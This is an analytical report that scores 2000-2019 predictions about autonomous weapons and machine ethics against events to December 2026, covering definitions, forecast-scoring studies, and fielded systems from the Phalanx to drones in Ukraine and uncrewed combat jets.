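# Predictions about autonomous weapons and machine ethics, 2000 to 2019, scored against what happened

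## What was predicted and how a prediction can be scored

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines able to take moral considerations into account when they act. Both subjects drew wide attention in the 2000s, when the United States began sending robots to war in large numbers. By 2007 it had deployed more than 5,000 of them in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to press reports cited in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy. Nearly all of those machines depended on human operators, and it was unclear how long that would last.

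Between 2000 and 2019 many people published predictions about autonomous weapons and machine ethics. The US Congress ordered the armed forces to make a third of certain aircraft and vehicles unmanned by set years. Military planners published roadmaps. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians. Campaigners warned of "killer robots" and called for a ban. Most of the dates in these documents have passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with the record up to December 2026. The result depends heavily on what the words meant and what counts as coming true.

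### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). Its central phrase, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a weapon system that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department dropped the word "human" when it reissued the directive in January 2023, but its announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, also found that the department had kept the definition.

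Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what "select" means. Under the current text of the Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is only semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile fired at one known column is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself for the last few miles (terminal guidance), while a missile sent to find and hit any tank of a given model is autonomous.

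The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them "without human intervention". In the ICRC's account, a person activates the weapon, its sensors then register heat, movement, shape, weight or a radio signal, and it strikes when the readings match a general target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The ICRC (2026) has since made this point central to its case for new rules.

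The Red Cross and the Defense Department treat mines differently. Mines fit the Red Cross description, and the ICRC calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. They would arguably meet the Defense Department's definition too, but the directive lists them among its exclusions.

The definitions differ on sensor-fused munitions, which scan the ground below them and fire at vehicles they detect. The ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. Under the US directive, the same munition would seem to be semi-autonomous if dropped on a tank column that an officer had chosen, because the officer picked the group. One such bombing run could therefore be enough to make a forecast that autonomous weapons would be used in combat by a given year true by the ICRC's definition but not by the directive's.

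Neither definition is settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what the term means. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the update should go further and count software that assigns targets to drones as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator. The ICRC excludes software that only aids human decisions. The scoring below also excludes it, and classes it as targeting support, because a person still formally decides on the attack. Otherwise, the scoring uses what the two definitions share but leaves out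 mines, since hardly anyone who wrote about armed robots had landmines in mind.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe autonomy by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time.

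The directive's categories roughly match these terms. Semi-autonomous weapons keep a person in the loop, at least for the choice of target. "Operator-supervised" autonomous weapons put a person on the loop, and the Department of Defense classes them as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. US policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

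One exemption from that senior review covers supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attack by striking objects such as missiles. The US Navy has carried one such weapon, the radar-directed Phalanx close-in weapon system (CIWS), since 1980. In automatic mode the gun searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire, because a missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds. During the Gulf War in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy chaff launched by the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds struck the Missouri. Such a gun nominally has a human on the loop, but a sailor may not be able to judge and cancel a burst within seconds, so the line between on and out of the loop depends on speed as much as on design.

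People disagree about when the first autonomous weapon appeared because they define the term differently. The date could be the nineteenth century if mines count, or around 1980 if defensive guns do. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, was in service in the 1990s. Someone who counts only machines that search for soldiers will name a later date or deny that any exist yet. Whether and when a prediction that autonomous weapons "will arrive" came true therefore depends on the definition used.

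### Machine ethics

The vocabulary of machine ethics covers a similar range. In a 2006 article, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished several kinds of ethical agent. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it that way. A cash machine pays out the right sum and an autopilot keeps passengers safe, though neither represents honesty or safety as a value. An explicit ethical agent works directly with ethical categories and computes what to do from them, much as a chess program does with positions and moves. A full ethical agent makes moral judgments and can justify them, as an adult human can, and people normally credit it with consciousness and free will.

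A prediction that "machines will behave ethically" was already true of implicit agents in 2006, while no accepted test exists for full agents. Most of the claims that anyone can check concern explicit agents, or software that falls between the two lower classes. Lin and colleagues proposed aiming for military robots that commit fewer unlawful acts than human soldiers do, a standard they considered low. Applying it requires data on the conduct of both robots and soldiers, and does not involve Moor's classes.

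### Four kinds of prediction

People who write about the future do several different things, and the evidence that bears on each one differs.

| Kind | What its author states | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will happen | Whether it happened by the date |
| Target | What someone in authority orders to happen | Whether those under the order carried it out by the date |
| Warning | What will happen unless someone stops it | Whether anyone stopped it and, if not, whether it happened |
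| Impossibility claim | What machines will not be able to do | Whether any machine has done it |

A target is an attempt to bring something about. Lin and colleagues list two "Congressional deadlines", for unmanned strike aircraft by 2010 and unmanned ground combat vehicles by 2015, and treat them as forces pushing the technology forward. A legislator may set a date he privately thinks is too early in order to hurry a reluctant service. If the service misses it, the cause may be money, politics or foot-dragging rather than anyone's false belief. A target can still be scored as met or missed, but a miss does not count against anyone's skill as a forecaster. However, someone else who reads the order and writes that a third of the fleet will be unmanned by 2010 has made a forecast and is accountable for its accuracy.

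Warnings raise the opposite difficulty, because the people who issue them hope to be wrong. In the early 1990s the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch warned of laser weapons designed to blind soldiers. States banned such lasers in 1995, and mass blinding on the battlefield never happened. The warning was wrong as a forecast, but it may have prevented the harm it described. Armies might also have dropped the lasers anyway, and we can't know which explanation is right. A warning that people heeded should therefore be left unscored rather than marked false.

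For autonomous weapons, this problem is smaller than it looks, because the preventive step campaigners asked for was a treaty and no treaty exists. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that on November 21, 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding one. They gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text whose legal status remains open. Since states have not banned these weapons, most warnings about what would happen "unless states ban them" can be checked like forecasts. Lesser measures may still have had some effect, and a verdict on a warning has to allow for that. For instance, the directive's extra layer of approval could have slowed American programs.

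One clear counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, but years without a counterexample don't prove it. If the claim covers a stated period, it can be scored as true once that period ends without a counterexample. A claim that something will "never" happen can only be scored as false, partly true or still open.

### Three thresholds and six verdicts

A technology can "arrive" at several points, often decades apart. The lowest threshold is a demonstration: the machine did the thing in a test. The middle one is fielding, which the Department of Defense defines as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". The highest is wide use in war, taken here to mean routine use by at least one side in an armed conflict, beyond isolated or disputed incidents. (Some scorers of technology forecasts have used technology readiness levels,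 a nine-step scale of maturity, for the same job.)

The author's own words choose the threshold where they can. "Will be possible" needs only a demonstration, and "will dominate the battlefield" needs wide use. Where the wording is silent, fielding is the default, because armed forces and legislators mostly cared about what would be in service. Each prediction then gets one of six verdicts:

- True by the date: the event reached the threshold on or before the date named.
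- True but later: it missed the date but reached the threshold by December 2026.
- Partly true: one separable part of the claim held and another did not, or the claim held only for a narrow class of machines.
- False: the date has passed and the event had still not happened by December 2026, or a machine has done what the author said no machine could do.
- Not yet due: the date lies after December 2026, or the claim is open-ended and nothing has refuted it.
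- Too vague to score: the wording does not settle what would count, or by when. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the technology to create fully autonomous robots responsibly was "near but not quite in hand". No later event could show that sentence to be wrong.

### One prediction at three thresholds

A prediction's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it names. If an engineer had written in 2005 that "armed robots will choose their own targets by 2015", the horizon would be ten years. Nobody made this exact prediction, but many real predictions resemble it.

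Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, "thinks" and acts. They also require some mobility, but a swiveling turret is enough. By that definition the Phalanx is arguably an armed robot, and the prediction had already come true 25 years before the engineer made it. It is fairer to assume that the engineer meant something new, a machine that travels out and looks for targets.

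If a demonstration is enough, the prediction came true by its date. One working type of machine meets this threshold, and the Harpy finds and attacks radars without a person choosing them. But the prediction deserves little credit because the Harpy was already flying before 2005, and a fair verdict has to include that fact.

The prediction is partly true at the fielding threshold. Several armed forces had the Harpy in service by 2015, but it attacked only radar transmitters. The armed robots that most people would have named that year were remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper, whose crews chose the targets. A generous scorer could call the prediction true because of the Harpy, but a strict one could object that the engineer wrote about armed robots in general, most of which did not choose their own targets.

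If the prediction means wide use in war, it was not true by 2015, because no force was then routinely sending out machines to pick their own targets. Whether it is finally scored "false" or "true but later" depends on the weapons now in use, above all in Ukraine. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is routine there, but that a typical strike by a single small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

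The same facts can support three different verdicts on one prediction, depending on the threshold. Enthusiasts can cite the demonstration to argue that forecasters were right, and skeptics can cite the war to disagree. No outside body has ruled on any of the predictions scored here. Each verdict therefore states the wording, date, threshold and evidence, so that a reader who prefers another threshold can rescore the prediction.

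### How the sample was chosen

The sample consists of predictions made between 2000 and 2019 about what autonomous weapons or moral machines would do, or what states would do about them. Each prediction must survive in a document with a known date and wording. The period starts in the year of the congressional order on unmanned vehicles and ends early enough to give even the latest predictions almost seven years to come true or fail.

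The sample consists largely of well-known predictions, most of them in English and many of them American, so it is not random. Bold claims get quoted more than cautious ones, and a prediction often becomes famous because it turned out strikingly right or wrong. The sample also lacks classified forecasts and those of Chinese and Russian planners, which may have been more or less accurate. If half of the sample came true, it would not follow that half of all predictions about autonomous weapons did. The cases can still show how particular predictions went wrong and whether people who otherwise agreed on very little made the same mistakes.

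## Earlier studies that scored military technology forecasts

Earlier studies that scored forecasts of military technology reached very different results. The most favorable gave a set of forecasts from the 1990s an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Another found that 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had succeeded. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted as success, so the scores probably exaggerate the difference in the forecasters' skill.

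### Eighty-one forecasts for the year 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded forecasts made in the 1990s about the year 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. They drew on five sources: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army study project called Army After Next, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a war novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 forecasts, more than any other source. After merging duplicates, Kott and Perconti had 81 forecasts in total.

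Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the Army then judged the statements, each working alone and only within their own fields. Every statement received between four and ten ratings, for a total of 637. Ratings ranged from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the ratings diverged, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view instead of averaging, and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

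Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, the system had reached technology readiness level 8 (a complete system exists and has passed its tests), a company offered it for sale, or any technologically developed country used it in operations, even experimentally. They did not require wider fielding because armies often don't field a new technology until a war makes them need it, and the timing of wars depends on politics. This standard is reasonable for people deciding which research to fund, but it falls between a demonstration and fielding as defined earlier, and well below wide use in war.

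The average score was 0.76. Statements about information technologies (sensors, command and control, cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and those about physical ones (weapons, armor, vehicles and aircraft) averaged 0.65. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Kott and Perconti counted every statement that scored at least 0.5 as correct, which gave 36 of the 38 information statements and 30 of the 43 physical ones. A chi-squared test gave P = 0.0044, meaning that a gap this large would occur less than once in 200 tries if both groups were equally easy to forecast. When they counted only scores above 0.5, the totals fell to 32 and 27, and P rose to 0.035.

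The test treats the 81 statements as independent, but they were not. The magazine article alone contained several statements about the same idea, a shared digital picture of the battlefield, and these would tend to succeed or fail together. The gap is probably real, since other studies also found it, but the P values overstate how certain it is.

Kott and Perconti also reported two looser measures. The first counted a statement as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and 66 of the 81 (81%) did. The second asked only whether a statement pointed to a line of research that had advanced significantly and was still attracting money, and 72 (89%) did. By the second measure, a forecast can count as a success even if nobody has built the weapon it predicted.

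### Automatic guns, unmanned tanks and swarms

A few of the 81 statements are directly about autonomous weapons. The clearest, from Peters's novel, is that a gun will automatically acquire a target and fire. Three of the five sources predicted swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. O'Hanlon expected a tank, gun or mortar to operate unmanned, and both he and Peters expected robotic ground vehicles to serve as scouts.

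Kott and Perconti published individual ratings for only two of these. Six of the eight ratings for the unmanned tank, gun or mortar were 1, one was 0.7 and one was 0. The robot scout scored slightly higher, with seven of its nine ratings at 1 and the others at 0.7 and 0.3. Neither statement requires autonomy, because a tank or scout vehicle that a soldier operates by remote control is also unmanned.

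Only category averages are public for the automatic gun and the swarms. The gun belongs to a group of nine line-of-sight weapons that averaged 0.50, the lowest of the seven categories, and the swarms belong to a group of 12 longer-range weapons that averaged 0.75. These averages are weak evidence of how any one statement scored. The line-of-sight group was bound to contain failures because its sources contradicted each other. Peters expected an electromagnetic gun aboard a gunship, while O'Hanlon wrote that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms.

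Read literally, Peters's statement about the gun was already true when he made it, because the Phalanx had been in service for 11 years. The assessors may have had a land weapon in mind, since the study was about ground warfare. But a rule that accepts any technology that arrived "by 2020" also accepts technology that existed before the forecast, so an author can get credit for describing the present.

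### What the average leaves out

Many of the original forecasts were conditional. For example, a forecast might say that a technology could become available by 2020 if certain research went well. Kott and Perconti reworded such forecasts as flat assertions that the technology would be available. This may have lowered the score, because it held authors to more than they had claimed. It also made it impossible to tell whether the authors had been suitably confident. If five of ten predicted things happened, an author who had called all ten "possible" would get the same score as one who had called them certain, even though the first author's confidence was better justified.

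The average leaves out statements that the two men considered too vague to assess, which the six verdicts used here include. It also leaves out technologies that belonged strictly to naval or air warfare, such as ships' defensive guns, and so excludes most questions about unmanned strike aircraft. The assessors finished by 2018, but some of the Army After Next forecasts were for 2025, so a few statements may have come true after the grading. If anything, this made the forecasters seem less accurate than they were.

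Kott and Perconti did not count what the forecasters failed to foresee, which they considered their most serious omission. An earlier study covered such misses for STAR21, a long forecast that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published for the Army in 1992. In *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists which of STAR21's predictions were about right, which were wrong, which had over- or underestimated progress, and what the forecast had missed.

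The scientists gave STAR21 a C. It was about right on roughly a quarter of the topics they listed. Another quarter had progressed more slowly than it predicted, and it had missed just under a quarter, including the World Wide Web, very small drones, and the robots that soldiers were by then sending into caves and up to roadside bombs. It was wrong about most of the rest. If the misses are excluded, the share it got about right rises to roughly a third, still less than half the share that Kott and Perconti found.

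Army scientists did the judging in both studies, so the type of judge can't explain the gap, but the type of question may. The STAR21 judges considered whether progress had kept the predicted pace after 16 years. Kott and Perconti's assessors considered whether the predicted technology existed at all, 18 to 27 years after the forecasts. In 2008, for example, Lyons and colleagues listed automated target recognition among the overestimated technologies, because the Army could collect the images but had no good way to interpret them. It has since become routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. STAR21's technology forecasts looked about 15 years ahead, so this forecast came true, but later than predicted.

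The favorable result has been repeated more widely than its qualifications. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) told a general military readership that long-term predictions are right about 70 to 80% of the time. He added that the Army should have known in the 1990s that its ill-fated Future Combat Systems program needed technology that was decades away. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), written for the NATO Defense College, put accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". Some definitions give a lower figure. If a statement must score above 0.5 to count as correct, 59 of the 81 pass, or 73%, and many more would probably fail if timing were also tested.

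### Whether and when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. According to Kott and Perconti, the success rates were 38 to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

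Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a technology would exist in 2020. The horizon is 20 years, and 30% of that is six years, so the forecast fails if the technology arrives before 2014 or after 2026. The table compares how three sets of rules would score this forecast.

| When the technology arrived | Kott and Perconti | Fye and colleagues | Verdict used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Success | Failure (too early) | True by the date |
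| 2017 | Success | Success | True by the date |
| 2024 | Failure | Success | True but later |
| Not by December 2026 | Failure | Failure | False |

Neither rule is stricter in every case. Fye and colleagues allow a delay of six years, which Kott and Perconti do not. But Kott and Perconti accept a technology that arrived at any time before the deadline, and many of the things people forecast in the 1990s were already in development. Kott and Perconti's rule therefore mainly tests whether something would happen, while Fye and colleagues' rule also tests when. Different forecasting methods seem to do better on each. Fye and colleagues found that expert judgment produced the largest number of forecasts that eventually came true, while methods based on numerical trends were the best at getting the date right. Timing errors were split about equally between too early and too late, so the experts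 weren't simply too optimistic.

The 30% window cannot fully explain the 14% figure, because a later study using the same window found much higher success rates. Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the 2013 study, applied the window to forecasts of ten years or more in 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. The forecasts covered technology and other subjects, such as population, energy and the economy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found a success rate of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. The sharp fall in accuracy beyond ten years in the 2013 study therefore probably depends a good deal on which forecasts were in its sample. However, Mullins's team could establish what had happened for only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, which weakens the later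 figures.

The team also found predictions that seemed to have come true before they were made. A 1964 study from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, predicted that soldiers would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. The researchers assumed that they must be misreading the forecast, and noted that checking it had required more interpretation. Peters's automatic gun presents the same difficulty. A scorer has to either give full credit for predicting something that already existed or guess what the author meant.

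### Why forecasts about computing did better

Older forecasts were also more accurate about information technologies than about other fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade these predictions. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of those about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in the other eight fields, including defense. The four worst-rated predictions included cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defense.

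Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing steadily becoming more powerful and cheaper, and only had to extend those trends. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but their data did not explain why.

Autonomous weapons were not necessarily easy to forecast, because they combine an information technology, the software that recognizes a target, with a physical one, the machine that has to reach the target and hit it. Kott and Perconti accordingly classified the self-firing gun under weapons. A forecaster who extended the trend in computing might have been right about the recognition software and wrong about the robot.

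Kahn and Wiener stated how sure they were, so their confidence can be tested against the results, which Kott and Perconti's rewording ruled out for the forecasts they studied. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible opinion could be found that each innovation was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. The panel accepted about 45% of the predictions. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) concludes that they were hugely overconfident. They may instead have meant that most items had a chance of perhaps 65 to 90%, which is still well above 45%. Muehlhauser considers this reading less likely, because Kahn and Wiener also printed a list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, and they must have been surer of the items on the first list.

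Muehlhauser also notes that no one knows how well other informed people would have done with the same list in 1967. This is also unknown for the later forecasts that have been scored. A score of 0.76 is impressive if experts at the time would have expected half of the statements to come true, but not if most of the systems were already being designed.

### O'Hanlon's marks for his own book

O'Hanlon's work allows a crude version of the missing comparison. In his 2000 book, he rated how fast 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. A "moderate" advance meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, a "high" one meant roughly 50 to 100%, and a "revolutionary" one meant that forces could do important things they previously could not even attempt. He argued against the popular view that a revolution in warfare was at hand, and expected revolutionary advances in only two technologies,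 computer hardware and computer software. He rated eight others, including robotics, "high" and the remaining 19 "moderate".

In 2018, O'Hanlon reviewed his 29 ratings in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. He left 19 unchanged and gave himself an A-minus. By his revised ratings, all eight of his "high" forecasts were wrong. Seven technologies, including chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, had made only moderate progress, while progress in robotics had been revolutionary. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high.

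A forecast of "moderate" for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, five more than O'Hanlon matched. But it would have missed computer hardware, software and robotics, the three that changed most, and O'Hanlon got two of those right. Counting correct forecasts gives jet fuel the same weight as drones, so the less useful forecast would have scored higher.

O'Hanlon attributes his error about robotics to assessing technologies one at a time, which kept him from seeing how much small, cheap processors would improve aircraft and other machines when engineers combined them. He did not foresee the wars after September 2001 either, which gave the US armed forces urgent reasons to arm drones and deploy them in large numbers. He also failed to anticipate how vulnerable to hacking modern weapons would become as the armed forces carelessly adopted computers. He thinks this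 vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the whole period.

He concludes that progress in a single technology is easier to forecast than what military organizations will do with several at once. His revised rating for robotics mostly reflects remotely piloted drones. For an autonomous weapon, the military must also be willing to let the machine attack without a person's approval. A forecaster in 2000 could have been right about the sensors, the software and the aircraft, and still have been wrong by years about when the weapon would arrive.

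## What autonomous targeting looked like by December 2026

By December 2026, machines had been choosing and attacking certain targets without a person's approval for more than 40 years. Most of those targets were incoming missiles or radar transmitters, which a sensor can pick out fairly easily. When the target was a vehicle or a human being, a person usually still chose it, and software either suggested the target beforehand or steered the weapon in the last seconds. Some reports describe drones finding and attacking such targets by themselves, in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine since 2023, but these reports rest on thin evidence or on claims by an interested party.

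### Defensive guns and launchers

Once a ship's crew switches a gun such as the Phalanx to automatic mode, the gun selects targets and fires without further human input. Nobody seriously disputes this, since navies have described these guns openly for decades.

Armies now use the same idea on land. Trophy, an Israeli system that has protected tanks since about 2010, detects an incoming rocket or missile by radar and fires a spray of metal pellets at it. The crew cannot approve each shot, because a rocket from a nearby building arrives in well under a second. Israeli tanks relied on Trophy routinely in Gaza after October 2023, so automatic defense against projectiles now counts as widely used in war.

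Automated air defenses have also killed friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In principle a person could have prevented each launch, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained their operators to trust the software.

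### Munitions that search for radars and tanks

The people who launch a Harpy choose only the area and the time, and the munition selects which radar to attack. Its successor, the Harop, can also carry a camera that lets an operator pick the target. Azerbaijan used Harops heavily against Armenian forces in 2020 but has not published how often operators chose the targets, so it is uncertain whether autonomous radar hunting has ever been widely used.

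General Anil Chauhan, formerly India's most senior officer, said that an Indian loitering munition may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident during the fighting of May 2025 (Sharma 2026, *Kirana Hills Strike*). According to Chauhan, it ran out of fuel while looking for radars near the city of Sargodha. Many people associate the hills with Pakistan's nuclear program, but he denied any intent to strike a nuclear site. His account doesn't settle whether the munition was selecting among radars by itself, though its operators evidently did not choose where it came down.

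Sensor-fused weapons have attacked vehicles in a similar way since April 2, 2003, when a US B-52 dropped them on an Iraqi tank column. The crew chose the column, and the bombs released small warheads that used infrared sensors to find individual vehicles within it. Whether autonomous weapons had attacked crewed vehicles by 2003 therefore depends on whether one uses the ICRC's definition or the US directive's.

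### South Korea's sentry gun

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun with cameras, to guard South Korea's border with North Korea. The gun detects and tracks people who approach, and can demand a password. In 2007 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that it had an automatic mode in which it could shoot without a human decision, although one of the gun's engineers said that a human should decide whether to shoot. When the South Korean army tested the gun in the demilitarized zone in 2010, a company spokesman said that it could not fire automatically.

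Both statements may be accurate. The company could have built an automatic mode and then left it out of the guns it supplied, or the army could have disabled it. Another South Korean manufacturer, DoDaam, did something similar with its Super aEgis II turret. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself. They said customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator now had to enter a password before the gun would shoot.

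The evidence for an automatic mode is reasonably good, but there is no evidence that a South Korean sentry gun has ever shot at a person without a human deciding to fire. Writers who cite the SGR-A1 as a fielded autonomous weapon are describing a capability its maker once advertised. In the publicly known trial, a soldier decided whether to fire.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many accounts name Libya in 2020 as the place where a drone first hunted people on its own. They rely on a short passage in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel was monitoring an arms embargo and was mainly concerned with how weapons had reached the country. It said that forces allied with the UN-recognized government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar with remotely piloted aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter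 that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but much weaker evidence of how operators used it there. The panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, name anyone a Kargu-2 had killed, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. It reported that Haftar's forces suffered heavily in the retreat, but other drones were attacking them at the same time.

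The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the company had earlier advertised the drone's ability to work autonomously. A drone can also fly on without a data link after a person has picked its target, which would be terminal guidance. The panel's use of the word "find" suggests that it meant more than this, but the published evidence fits either reading. If a prediction depends on the Kargu-2 alone, a verdict of "true" has to be marked as disputed.

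### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, but most are not autonomous. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, calls the drones semi-autonomous and repeats an estimate that they had destroyed two-thirds of the Russian tanks lost in the war. The typical weapon is a small quadcopter costing about $500. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it into the target, making every decision until it explodes.

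Radio jamming gave both sides a reason to automate the end of a drone's flight. A drone often loses its video link in the last few hundred meters, because jamming is strongest near the target and the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then tracks the vehicle by comparing each new camera image with the last, and steers toward it. The American Switchblade, a munition small enough to carry in a backpack, could already lock on to a target in the early 2010s.

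CSIS estimated in 2025 that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, but only a small minority of drones had it. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. That year the American-German company Auterion had a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, enough for about 0.7% of them. Other companies also supplied guidance modules, so the true share was higher, but these figures suggest that terminal guidance was in regular use but was not the standard way of attacking. Both armies also fly drones on long fiber-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. The cable removes the main reason for automating the attack and keeps the pilot in control to the end.

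Reports of fuller autonomy are rarer. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that a Ukrainian quadcopter, the Saker Scout, had found and attacked Russian vehicles without human involvement on a small scale, but the magazine's source was the manufacturer. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured drones, which carried a camera and a powerful Nvidia processor. Such hardware is evidence of what a drone might be able to do, but not of whether its operators let it choose targets on a particular flight. Both sources also have reasons to exaggerate, since the manufacturer wants to sell drones and the agency wants tighter export controls on chips.

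Developers have practical reasons for keeping a person involved. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, interviewed several Ukrainian drone companies, all of which said they leave the final decision to strike to a person. One developer, Matviyuk, said that automatic targeting would catch less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (quoted in Air Force Times' copy of the article). Companies that sell to Western governments may prefer to say that a person decides, but Matviyuk's estimate would not help sell his software, and CSIS also found that three to six people take part in a typical strike.

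### Ground robots

Ukraine also uses thousands of ground robots, mostly to carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Some carry machine guns or explosives. The defense ministry aimed to supply 15,000 ground robots in 2025. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025, another brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines.

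These operations were unmanned, but people controlled the robots and decided when to shoot. Wheeled and tracked robots have more trouble than aircraft navigating on their own because of mud, craters and rubble, so operators usually drive them by video. The Ukrainian units published footage of both operations, so there is good evidence that armed ground robots have been used in combat, but there is no comparable evidence of one choosing its own targets.

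### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Several countries are now testing or buying uncrewed jets that can carry air-to-air missiles or bombs. The US Air Force calls its versions "collaborative combat aircraft" because they are meant to accompany crewed fighters. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. At the end of November 2025, the Turkish manufacturer Baykar announced that its Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat did the same in Australia in December 2025.

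Software on these aircraft handles most of the flying, including keeping formation and following a route. In 2023 it also flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots aboard. The air forces concerned say a person will still authorize any use of weapons. Both missile shots showed that an uncrewed jet can fight, but they were planned tests against known targets and did not demonstrate a jet choosing its own.

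China may be ahead in fielding uncrewed combat jets. It has shown its GJ-11, a stealthy drone with an internal weapons bay, flying beside crewed fighters, and some analysts believe it is in service. China publishes little about how the aircraft works. There is no public evidence that any jet of this kind has chosen and attacked a target in war.

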